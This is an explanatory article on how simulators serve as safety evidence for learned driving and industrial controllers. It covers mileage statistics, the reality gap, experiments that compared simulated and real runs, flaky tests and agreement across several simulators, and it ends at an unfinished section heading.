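# Simulators as safety evidence for learned controllers in autonomous driving and industrial control

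## How simulators are used to argue that a learned controller is safe

A learned controller is software that operates a vehicle or machine and learned at least part of its behaviour from data or by trial and error. Driverless taxis use learned controllers, and engineers have begun to use them to run industrial equipment such as cooling systems and chemical reactors. Developers test them mostly in simulators, computer models of the road or plant in which a controller can fail without hurting anyone. Companies then use the results as part of their argument that a controller is safe to put into service. The strength of that evidence depends largely on what the simulator leaves out.

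Engineers use the word "scenario" for a described situation that a test plays out. In one scenario, a driverless taxi passes a parked van at 30 miles an hour just as a pedestrian steps out from behind it, and the controller has to detect the pedestrian and brake. In another, a neural network sets the coolant valve in a chemical reactor, and the incoming feed suddenly arrives ten degrees too hot. The controller has to open the valve early enough to keep the reactor below its temperature limit. A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather for a taxi, or certain feeds and loads for a reactor.

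### Kinds of simulated test

The simplest test replays a recording. The controller receives camera images from an earlier drive, and the tester checks whether it would have braked. But the recorded car keeps its recorded speed whatever the controller decides, so a replay cannot show whether the braking would have been enough. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the American robotaxi company Waymo, compares the method to "stepping into a video replay". In closed-loop simulation, the controller's actions change what it senses next. When the controller brakes, the simulated taxi slows, and the next image shows the pedestrian from slightly further back than it otherwise would. In the reactor test, opening the valve lowers the next temperature reading.

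Closed-loop tests differ in how much of the equipment is real. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, sets out the usual labels. In model-in-the-loop testing, even the driving logic is a computational model. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the real control software and simulates the sensors, the machine and the surroundings. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical hardware, such as a car's control computer or, in a plant, the real control unit wired to a computer that calculates reactor temperatures. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car moves while some or all of its surroundings are virtual. Mixed-reality testing is similar, but engineers insert simulated objects, such as a pedestrian, into the real sensor data of a moving car.

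All of these can serve verification or validation. Verification checks a system against its written specification, such as a requirement that the brake command follow a detection within 0.3 seconds. Validation checks whether the system does its job in use. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) quotes an international standard that defines validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A braking controller can pass verification and fail validation if its specification does not cover pedestrians behind vans.

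The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated run and in the matching real run. Fidelity is how accurately a simulator reproduces a stated property of the real system, and it can vary between properties. For example, a simulator may reproduce braking distance on dry asphalt to within a few centimetres but render camera images at dusk poorly. The reality gap can lead to a false pass, in which a simulated taxi stops in time for a pedestrian but the real one would not have. False passes can put dangerous machines into service. The gap can also lead to a false alarm, in which the simulated taxi hits the pedestrian but the real one would have stopped, and engineers waste time on a fault in the simulator.

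### The statistical case for simulation

Fatal crashes are rare, so estimating their rate takes many miles of driving. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their fatality rate is no higher.

Suppose a car has a fixed probability F of a fatal failure in any one mile, and that the miles are independent of one another. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then (1 − F)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean record over n miles would be a surprising piece of luck for so bad a car, and the tester can rule out a rate of F or higher with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

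n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F).

For a small failure rate F, ln(1 − F) is about −F, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n ≈ 3/F. Equivalently, n miles without a failure put a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. If F is 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour covers about 22 million miles a year and would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

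That is the lenient case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a human-level fatality rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. More common events require far less driving. Under 4 million miles without a reported injury are enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

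Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016. In September 2026 Waymo reported more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June, about the same as the RAND figure. The two are only loosely comparable, because the RAND figure is for miles without any deaths, while Waymo compared its injury crashes and serious crashes with human benchmarks and did not count deaths separately in its announcement.

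Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher quoted by Jones (2025) in the mailing-list exchange *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the RAND argument also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) lists software updates among the things that break the assumption of a constant failure rate. Strictly, every update resets n to zero, because the clean miles belong to the old version. A developer can argue that most of the old behaviour carries over, but this is hard to demonstrate for a neural network, since retraining adjusts parameters throughout the network and a fix for late braking may alter how the car merges. A company that updates its software every few months will not drive 275 million miles on any one version unless its fleet is enormous.

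Simulation addresses both difficulties. Engineers can run the pedestrian test ten thousand times overnight on the new version, with the van in different places and the pedestrian at different speeds, without hurting anyone. Kalra and Paddock list virtual testing among the methods that should supplement road driving, but add that even with such methods it may be impossible to establish safety before the cars go on sale.

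### What clean simulated miles cannot bound

Developers now run simulated miles by the billion; Waymo writes of tens of billions. It is tempting to put such a number straight into the 3/n formula. To see what goes wrong, split the real failure rate into two parts:

F = S + U

where S is the rate of failures that the simulator can produce and U is the rate of failures that it cannot. Ten billion simulated miles without a fatal crash put an upper bound on S of 3 in 10 billion per mile. That is 0.03 deaths per 100 million miles, about 36 times below the human rate. About U they give no information whatever. The probability of a clean run is roughly e^(−nS), an expression in which U does not appear, so the run would have looked the same whether U was zero or ruinous.

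Suppose that road salt on the camera lens hides pedestrians at dusk, and that this fault kills one person every 50 million miles. The real fatality rate is then at least 2 per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. If the simulator always draws images through a clean lens, another ninety billion simulated miles would not reveal the fault. The same problem arises in the reactor if the real valve sticks for four seconds before it moves but the simulated valve always moves at once. The network can pass every simulated run and still overheat the real vessel.

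Engineers can move a failure from U to S by adding its cause, such as dirty lenses, to the simulator, and much of simulator development consists of such additions. But they cannot add an effect that nobody has thought of, so a bound on U has to come from outside the simulator: road miles, track tests, incident records, or measurements showing that some missing effect is harmless.

Even the bound on S applies to real driving only if the simulated miles contain dangerous situations about as often as real miles do, and if simulated crashes occur in the same situations as real ones would.

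### Where error enters

**The choice of scenarios.** Zhao and colleagues define the quantity that testers want as the probability of failure per scenario. To calculate it, testers multiply the controller's failure probability in each kind of scenario by how often that kind occurs in service, then add up the results. The frequencies therefore affect the total as much as the controller's failure probabilities do. If pedestrians step out from behind vans in one scenario out of 10,000 in a quiet suburb and in one out of 200 near a school, a controller that handles this badly faces fifty times as much risk from it near the school.

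Developers usually run hard scenarios far more often than they occur on the road, to find faults sooner. The raw failure count then doesn't estimate the failure rate on the road unless testers correct it with importance sampling, the statistical technique behind the University of Michigan's crash-rate estimates. Hard scenarios also do not always find the faults that matter. Zhao and colleagues recall a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so removing hundreds of them barely changes the risk. In their model, neither hand-picked scenarios nor plain mileage is always better. Hand-picked scenarios do better when the dangerous fault occurs in a rare situation, and plain mileage does better when it occurs in a common one while the testers spread their effort across many others.

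**The models of the world, the sensors and the other road users.** Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six components, each of which can be real or simulated. In their scheme, "scenario" means only the road and the conditions. The right-hand column applies the scheme to the pedestrian behind the van.

| Component | What it covers | How it could cause a false pass |
|---|---|---|
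| Scenario | Road layout, weather, light | The simulated street is dry and the real one is wet |
| Actors | Other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | The simulated pedestrian walks steadily; a real child runs, then stops |
| Perception | Sensors and what they deliver | The simulated camera has no glare |
| Localization | The car's estimate of its own position and state | The simulator supplies the exact position; the real estimate is half a metre out |
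| Actuation | Steering, brakes, throttle, vehicle motion | Simulated brakes act at once; real brake pressure takes time to build |
| Control computer | The driving software and the machine that runs it | A fast office machine keeps up; the computer in the car drops images under load |

The reactor has its own versions: a thermometer that lags, a valve that sticks, a control unit that misses a cycle.

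Hardware-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop tests remove some of these sources of error by replacing modelled parts with real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the labels do not specify which parts are real, so a reader of a test report has to check each component. Their review also suggests that research has concentrated on making simulators more realistic, with much less work on whether the realism changes any verdict. About 76% of the 235 studies try to narrow the reality gap. Only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, out of sensor match, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes, and even reporting several kinds does not by itself show that a given discrepancy would turn a pass into a fail. A more lifelike camera image is therefore weak evidence that the simulated taxi and the real one will stop in the same place. Regulators now want developers to answer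 this sort of question in a credibility assessment, a documented check that the whole simulation toolchain is accurate enough for the claim it supports.

The value of a simulated test as safety evidence depends partly on the rule for passing. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it through without any change. A careful driver and a reckless one would both pass, so the test cannot distinguish between them. Loose rules of this kind produce false passes even in a perfect simulator. The opposite mistake produces false alarms, as when testers have another car cut in too late for any vehicle with ordinary brakes to avoid it. Results also depend on what counts as a failure. Some methods count only collisions, others add traffic violations, and others calculate a risk score without requiring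 an actual violation. A reactor test that checks only whether the temperature crossed the limit will pass a run that came within a tenth of a degree of it.

### Sifakis's objection to simulated mileage

In an October 2026 interview, Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on automatically checking hardware and software designs, rejected the use of simulated mileage as proof of safety. The interview, published by 肖 (2026) as *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, refers to American claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, which Sifakis dismissed as technically meaningless. He said that companies must state how simulated miles relate to real ones and disclose the weather, roads and vehicle configuration they simulated. His main objection was that the industry lacks coverage criteria, which are rules for deciding whether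 the tests have exercised all the dangerous situations that could arise. He argued that nobody has a scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe without such criteria.

The tone of Sifakis's criticism varies with the outlet. 吴 (2026), in *图灵奖得主希发基思：警惕AI“要挟式”示强，AI闯祸必须对开发者追责*, reported a milder version a day earlier, in which simulated mileage alone can hardly show how safe a car is and needs to be considered alongside real driving. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, a paper from September, is as blunt as in the Yicai interview, writing that simulated mileage has "no technical value" as a criterion. Li and Wang (2023), in *Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, had already argued that even an extremely high number of simulated miles is not sufficient. Since June 2026, Sifakis has also been chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao Mobility,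 a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans a fleet of 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. This may be relevant when he criticizes American firms, though it does not affect whether his argument is sound.

Testers can measure coverage of ordinary software by counting the lines or branches that the tests have executed. A neural network has no comparable structure to count, so testers try to measure coverage of the outside world instead. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) lists coverage of scenarios, of situations and of requirements. These measures are hard to define because speed, distance and light vary continuously. Someone has to choose how finely to divide them, and the coverage figure depends on whether pedestrian speed, for example, is split into three bands or thirty.

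A harder problem, and probably the best part of Sifakis's case, is that any coverage criterion assumes the result of one test also holds for similar tests. Testers assume that a car which handles a difficult junction will handle the same junction with less traffic, and that a car which completes a manoeuvre from one position would also complete it from any point along the way. Li and colleagues call these properties rationality and determinacy. They tested eight openly available autopilots, and most lacked them. Passing a test at 30 miles an hour may therefore be little evidence that a car would pass at 25. Commercial robotaxis may well behave more consistently, but it is up to their makers to show that they do.

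The usual reply is that no serious developer rests its argument on simulated mileage alone. Waymo set out its position before the October interviews. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026) quotes the company's description of simulation as one of three pillars of its approach to safety, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) names the three as the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. The Critic is an automated reviewer that looks for poor driving both on the road and in simulation. Waymo also runs a separate safety layer in the car, which checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and holds a formal safety review before deployment. This kind of argument is called a safety case, which uses structured reasoning and evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a safety case,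 simulation need not bound U, because other evidence can.

This is a fair answer to the objection that simulated mileage proves nothing, but only if the other evidence is independent, which there is some reason to doubt. Waymo says that a single foundation model, a large neural network, powers its whole AI system, including the Driver and the Simulator. If that model represents flooded roads poorly, for example, the car may misjudge them and the simulator may render them wrongly in the same way. The company says that without a good Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework", and the same concern applies to the simulator. Road miles are the part of the safety case least affected by this problem.

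Sifakis's own remedy also has a gap. As Zhao and colleagues note, complete coverage by some criterion still leaves the remaining risk unknown, because a coverage score shows which situations the testers tried but not how often each will occur or how often the car will fail in it.

### Risk Estimation Fidelity

Zhao and colleagues offer a way to put a number on the link between simulated and real results. They call it Risk Estimation Fidelity. Testers estimate a failure rate per scenario on the road, θr, and another from comparable scenarios in the simulator, θs. The simulator meets the standard if, with probability at least 1 − α, the two estimates differ by no more than a chosen tolerance ε:

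Pr(|θs − θr| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α.

Any difference between road and simulated results is partly due to chance in both samples, which more testing reduces. The rest is due to the simulator's bias, which running more simulations does not remove.

The worked example counts near misses as failures. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). To pass, the simulator needs at least a 95% probability that its near-miss rate is within 2 percentage points of the real rate. It fails, because the calculated probability is about 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%, which is still too low. The engineers then rebuild the simulator, and it passes with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%). They run it 50,000 times, obtain a rate of 2.83%, and widen the statistical interval by the 2-point tolerance on each side. The resulting 90% interval for the real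 rate is 0.7% to 5.0%.

This result is disappointing because, by the same approximation, the 500 road scenarios by themselves give a narrower 90% interval of about 2.1% to 4.7%. Zhao and colleagues present the example as a demonstration of feasibility and expect the benefit to come from a smaller ε. But a smaller ε needs more road data, because with 500 road scenarios, chance alone keeps this tolerance above about 1.6 percentage points, however good the simulator is.

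Unlike a count of simulated miles, the measure can reveal a large U as a mismatch between the two rates, because the road sample contains both failures the simulator can produce and failures it cannot. This works for near misses at 3%, but not for deaths at one per 100 million miles, since a road sample of any practical size would contain none. Zhao and colleagues leave rare failures to later work. They also acknowledge that their definition treats pessimistic and optimistic simulators alike, although only the optimistic ones endanger people. The two rates can also match when the failures differ. For example, a simulated taxi that clips cyclists and a real one that brakes late for pedestrians could both have a rate of 3%. To detect this, testers have to stage the same scenario in the simulator and on a physical car and compare the runs one by one.

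## The same driving test in a simulator and on a physical car

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, made this kind of run-by-run comparison with a model car. They tested the car around obstacles on an indoor track and a digital copy of it in the same scenarios in a simulator. They also tested two settings that mixed real and simulated parts. The driving software was the same in all four settings, so any difference in the results had to come from the setting or from chance.

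### The car, the settings and the scenarios

The car was a Donkey Car, an open-source kit that researchers often use. It carried a camera and a lidar-type depth sensor with a range of 5 metres, and four infrared cameras around the room tracked its position to within a millimetre. The team built the simulated track from measurements of the real lane markings, covered its floor with photographs of the real one, and gave the simulated depth sensor the same resolution as the physical sensor.

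| Setting | What the driving software receives | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated sensor data | The simulated car |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated sensor data | The real car |
| Mixed reality | Real sensor data with simulated obstacles added | The real car |
| Real world | Real sensor data | The real car |

In the vehicle-in-the-loop setting, tracking cameras measure the real car's position, and the simulator renders the view from the matching place on the simulated track. The driving software chooses a command based on that image, and the real car carries it out. In mixed reality, the simulator renders only the obstacles, and the system overlays them on the live camera image. For the depth sensor, the system keeps the nearer of the real and simulated distances at each point, so a simulated box hides the real wall behind it.

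The driving software ran on the same workstation in every setting, so slow onboard computing, one of the sources of error listed earlier, did not affect the results.

The team tested two driving systems. The first was an end-to-end neural network, which turns camera images directly into driving commands. They trained it on nearly 180,000 images, including mirrored copies, from 50 real laps of the laboratory track. The second was a modular system that uses the depth sensor. It groups nearby depth readings, treats each group as an obstacle, and plans and follows a path around the obstacles. None of these steps was learned from data, so only the end-to-end network is a learned controller in the strict sense. An experimenter can replace the parts of a modular system one at a time, which proved useful later.

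In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood on straight stretches in clear view. In the harder one, the first obstacle stood on a bend and the second just after it, which left little time to react. The third scenario took place in an unfamiliar and more cluttered room, on a track with a different shape and floor colour, thinner lane markings and no centre line.

### Failures in the four settings

A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. In the first room, the team drove the real car at least five times per scenario and continued until it had four successful runs. The modular system needed eight runs to reach four successes in the harder scenario. The team then did the same number of runs in the other settings.

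| Driving system and scenario | Real world | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, harder | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
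| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

In the easy scenario, every run passed in every setting, so the comparison could not have revealed a false pass or a false alarm. If the team had stopped there, the simulator would have had a perfect record. A developer who validates a simulator mostly on easy scenarios will get the same misleadingly good result.

In the harder scenario, simulation produced a false pass for the modular system, which failed half of its real runs but none of its software-in-the-loop runs. It produced a false alarm for the end-to-end network, which completed all five real runs but failed all five simulated ones. In the unfamiliar room, the network got a false pass instead. It passed every simulated run but left the track in all three real runs, after completing 37% of the lap on average.

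The false alarm probably occurred because the network had trained only on real images, and the simulated ones looked different. On a standard scale of image similarity, where 1 means identical, the simulated images scored about 0.2 against their real counterparts. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the false pass in the unfamiliar room occurred because the simulator's unchanging scenery did not reproduce what made the real room unfamiliar. They did not test this explanation, and it is a little odd that the network failed with simulated images in one room but performed perfectly with them in another.

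*Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026), a set of lecture slides from September, summarizes the experiment as showing that end-to-end systems look worse in simulation than they are and modular systems look better. That was true in the harder scenario, but in the unfamiliar room the end-to-end network looked better in simulation. A developer therefore cannot correct a simulator's results by assuming that it always makes one type of system look worse and discounting that system's failures.

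Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real-world tests in all six rows. Counts can match by chance, so the team also compared where the failures happened. In mixed reality, the modular system hit the obstacle at the same place as in the real runs, though it left the lane at slightly different points. The two vehicle-in-the-loop failures matched the real runs less closely, because the car hit a different obstacle and left the lane in a different part of the track.

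The team also measured the distance between whole paths, using the Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path while a dog walks the other, with neither turning back. For the end-to-end network in the harder scenario, the simulated path was 3.25 metres from the real one by this measure, on a track only 4 metres across, while the mixed-reality path was 0.30 metres from it.

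### Isolating the cause

The modular system's false pass could have come from its perception, the way the simulated car moved, or both. To find out, the team bypassed the obstacle detector and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. They then repeated the harder scenario eight times with the real car and eight times in software-in-the-loop simulation.

When given the obstacles' true positions, the system passed all sixteen runs. The planner and controller could evidently handle the scenario, so the failures on the physical car must have come from perception. The detector had picked up the obstacles too late on the car, but the simulated depth sensor gave it cleaner readings, which hid the fault. Using true positions also reduced the distance between the simulated and real paths from 1.37 metres to 0.25 metres.

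This is stronger evidence than the failure counts alone because the team changed only one part. They could not run the same comparison on the end-to-end network, which has no separate obstacle detector to bypass. The network's two mismatches have plausible explanations, but nobody has isolated the cause of either in the same way.

### Throttle, steering and braking

In separate tests, the team sent identical commands to the real and simulated cars and compared how they moved. The errors were large:

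| Test | Real car | Error of the simulated car |
|---|---|---|
| Distance under fixed throttle | 2.87 m | 0.87 m too far (30%) |
| Average speed under fixed throttle | 0.61 m/s | 0.43 m/s too slow (70%) |
| Turning radius, left | 1.79 m | 0.81 m too tight (45%) |
| Turning radius, right | 1.14 m | 0.16 m too tight (14%) |
| Braking distance | 0.18 m | 0.02 m too short (12%) |

The two throttle figures are hard to reconcile, since a car that is slower over the same three seconds should not travel further. The steering result is easier to understand. The real car turned less sharply to the left than to the right, and the team suspects that the digital copy was calibrated on right turns.

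Vehicle-in-the-loop testing uses the real car, so it removed nearly all the throttle and steering error. It was no better on braking distance, where it overshot by 5 centimetres.

Despite errors of this size in the simulated car's movement, the simulated and real cars both passed every run and took similar paths when the modular system knew the true obstacle positions. This is probably because of feedback. In normal driving, the controller detects that the car is drifting off its path and steers back, which hides much of the difference between the two cars. The throttle and steering tests used commands fixed in advance, so errors built up. A simulator's largest measured error is therefore not necessarily the one that changes the test result.

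This may not hold at higher speeds. The model car moved at roughly walking pace, with plenty of room to correct itself. If a full-size car needs 40 metres to stop and the simulator underestimates that distance by 12%, the simulated car stops almost 5 metres early. With a pedestrian 38 metres away, the simulated car would stop in time but the real car would not, and steering feedback can't make up for that error.

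### What mixed reality can and cannot replace

Mixed reality performed well because most of what the software received was real. Its camera images scored 0.93 for similarity in the obstacle tests, and its average depth error was about 4 centimetres, compared with 11 for full simulation. The matching failures are better evidence than the image score, which is high partly because each image is real except for one pasted box.

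The pasted obstacles did not always match the real ones. With a single obstacle 1.2 metres ahead, the overlap between the drawn box and the real one was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. With two obstacles towards the edges of the image at 1.6 metres, it fell to 0.29, probably because of lens distortion. Using this set-up to test objects at the edge of view could therefore introduce a new reality gap.

Mixed reality also lacks many of simulation's advantages, since it needs a car, a track and a tracking system and runs no faster than real time. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend simulation for early and broad testing, and the other settings for replaying the most important cases.

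The small number of runs limits all of these findings. If the real and simulated modular systems were equally likely to fail, all four failures in the sixteen runs would fall on the real side about once in 26 times. For the end-to-end network, the corresponding figures are once in 252 for the harder scenario and once in 20 for the unfamiliar room. The false alarm is therefore well established. The two false passes are less certain, although the test with true obstacle positions supports the first. Mixed reality's match of four failures in eight is also weak evidence, because that result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

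The team also used only two indoor tracks, a car without a real car's weight or suspension, and a simulator whose images were not fully photorealistic. They acknowledge that these limitations may have exaggerated the mismatches, but they expect similar mismatches, though of different sizes, with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles. Stocco's slides describe newer tests on a full-size Volkswagen Passat, in which engineers corrupt the camera images while the car drives.

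### A full-size car on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues had earlier compared simulated and real results on a full-size car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They used a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, at a test site in California. They built a detailed digital copy of the site from laser scans and photographs.

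In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The team varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run failed if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2% failed. The team chose seven cases to repeat on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform: two that had failed in simulation, three that had passed but lay close to failures, and two that had passed comfortably.

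| Simulated result | Track runs | Failed on the track | Passed on the track | Simulated result held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 5 | 3 | 62.5% |
| Pass | 15 | 1 | 14 | 93.3% |

The five confirmed failures included a collision with the dummy. The single false pass was a near miss. The car's centre stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation, but came within 1.94 metres in one track run.

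The simulator was clearly useful for finding dangerous cases. Track runs chosen at random from a scenario would have produced about one failure in 50, but the team used the simulator to choose eight runs, and five ended in failure. This matters because eight people need half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

Simulated passes may be unsafe to rely on despite the 93.3% figure, because they were about fifty times as common as simulated failures. Even a small share of false passes can therefore outnumber the real failures that the simulator finds. About 26 of the 1,294 simulated runs failed, and if 62.5% of these failures are real, the simulator found 16 real failures. If one in 15 of the remaining 1,268 passes is false, it missed about 85. That estimate is too pessimistic, since ten of the fifteen track runs came from cases chosen for being close to failure.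 But a false-pass rate of only one in 80 would leave as many real failures among the simulated passes as among the simulated failures, and fifteen runs are too few to distinguish that rate from zero.

The causes of failure also differed from those in the model-car experiment. Fremont and colleagues traced the collision to perception, because Apollo had lost sight of the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The other four failures, including the false pass, came from planning, as the car switched back and forth between giving way and going first. In the slides, Stocco calls perception the dominant source of failure, but that conclusion is based on the two systems in the model-car study and should not be generalized to all driving software.

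### Different results from the same test

The Lincoln's results varied widely between repeats of the same test. In one case, its closest distance to the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To remove that source of variation, the team measured the actual timing of several track runs and re-simulated each one five times using those timings. The simulated paths still differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 on a worst-case measure that combines metres and seconds, and from one another by about 1 to 4. The simulator was deterministic (identical inputs produced identical outputs), so the variation among the simulations had to come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

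Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with nothing changed. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency among the causes of flakiness in simulators. With concurrency, several processes run at once, so a camera image may reach the driving software just before a decision in one run and just after it in the next.

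Estimates of how often simulated driving tests are flaky, passing on one run and failing on another, vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. A later study by Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the scenarios run in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, were potentially flaky, according to a summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). Amini and colleagues had also found flaky results to be common and had trained classifiers to predict from a few runs which tests were flaky, according to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025).

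A single simulated pass is weak evidence in these conditions. A car that fails a scenario 30% of the time will pass a single run 70% of the time and three runs in a row 34% of the time. Repeating the test gives a better estimate of the failure rate in the simulator, but it does not correct errors that affect every run.

Some researchers discard flaky tests, as the 2022 study did when it built its dataset. This is reasonable for training a classifier but risky for a safety argument. A tiny difference in timing is most likely to change the result when the car only just stops in time or only just fails to, so discarding flaky tests may remove many of the close calls. Fremont and colleagues treat wide variation as a possible sign that the driving software is too sensitive to small changes.

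Making the simulator fully deterministic does not solve the problem either, because every run from the same starting conditions then has the same result. The real modular system failed four of its eight runs in the harder scenario, and such a simulator could not reproduce that 50% failure rate. Testers would have to add variation deliberately, for example in sensor noise or starting position, and they would first have to measure the real variation to know how much to add.

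### Different results from different simulators

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested the same pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene as simple as they could, with a straight road, one car, one pedestrian and no buildings. A search algorithm looked for dangerous scenarios and produced 400 in each simulator. They counted a safety violation when the system failed to detect the pedestrian and the car came very close to them in distance or time. They then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other.

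Of 229 violations found in PreScan, only 78 (34%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC. Of 236 found in Pro-SiVIC, 212 (90%) recurred in PreScan. Most of the PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC did so because the car and pedestrian no longer came close to each other, which suggests that the simulators model movement differently. In another 45 cases they still came close, but the system now detected the pedestrian. The only general finding that held in both simulators was that the warning system did badly when the car was travelling at 72 km/h or more.

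A developer who tested only in Pro-SiVIC would have found a different set of faults from one who tested only in PreScan. The study did not include a real car, so it cannot show which set was closer to the faults a real car would have. Borg and colleagues recommend testing in several simulators, and later researchers have tried to make use of the differences between them.

In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), Biagiola and colleagues ran lane-keeping software in two general-purpose simulators, which they called digital siblings, and gave priority to failures that appeared in both. The pair predicted failures better than either simulator did alone. However, the predictions were checked against a digital twin, a simulation matched more closely to a particular scale-model car, so the study shows that two simulators can predict the results of a third.

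Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco ran every test in several simulators during the search, steering it towards roads on which the car failed in all of them. They call such failures valid. By this definition, 70% of the failures their method found were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a single simulator. The researchers assume that a failure in all three of their simulators indicates a real defect, but the percentages measure only agreement among simulators.

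The newest method, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), saves computing time by predicting when a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one will disagree. *SimFusion* trains a classifier to predict whether the two will give the same verdict on a scenario, then runs the fast simulator where it expects agreement and the detailed one everywhere else. In the same amount of time, this found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed by the detailed simulator as running that simulator alone. The method treats the two kinds of disagreement differently. A failure that appears only in the fast simulator wastes effort, but one that appears only in the detailed simulator could go unnoticed, so the method runs the detailed simulator whenever disagreement seems likely. Both driving systems in the study also run on real research vehicles, but the study used the detailed simulator as its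 ground truth.

### When agreement between simulators is evidence

Two simulators that agree are better evidence than one only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each wrongly passes 10% of the scenarios that a real car would fail, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly pass 1% of those scenarios. But if half of each simulator's errors come from something neither models, such as glare, both will wrongly pass about 5%. Adding more simulators that also omit glare can't bring the figure below 5%. Agreement therefore gives no information about U, the rate of failures that none of the simulators can produce.

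In the model-car experiment, the end-to-end network failed all five runs of the harder scenario in software-in-the-loop testing and all five in vehicle-in-the-loop testing. Both results were false alarms. The likely cause was the simulated images, which both tests used, although the first had a simulated car and the second a real one. A tester who treated the two results as independent confirmation would have become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

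The way these methods use agreement is also better suited to finding bugs than to arguing that a car is safe. Setting aside failures that appear in only one simulator reduces false alarms, which saves engineers' time. But if only one of the three simulators can model dirty camera lenses, only that one will show the failures they cause, and a search for agreement will give those failures low priority. For a safety argument, it makes more sense to treat a failure in any simulator as real until someone has explained it.

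When two simulators give different verdicts on the same scenario, at least one of them must be wrong about the real car, leaving aside results that change from run to run. Such scenarios are good candidates for scarce track time. Testers also need to track-test some scenarios on which the simulators agree, because only those tests can expose an error that all the simulators share.

### How rarely researchers check the verdict

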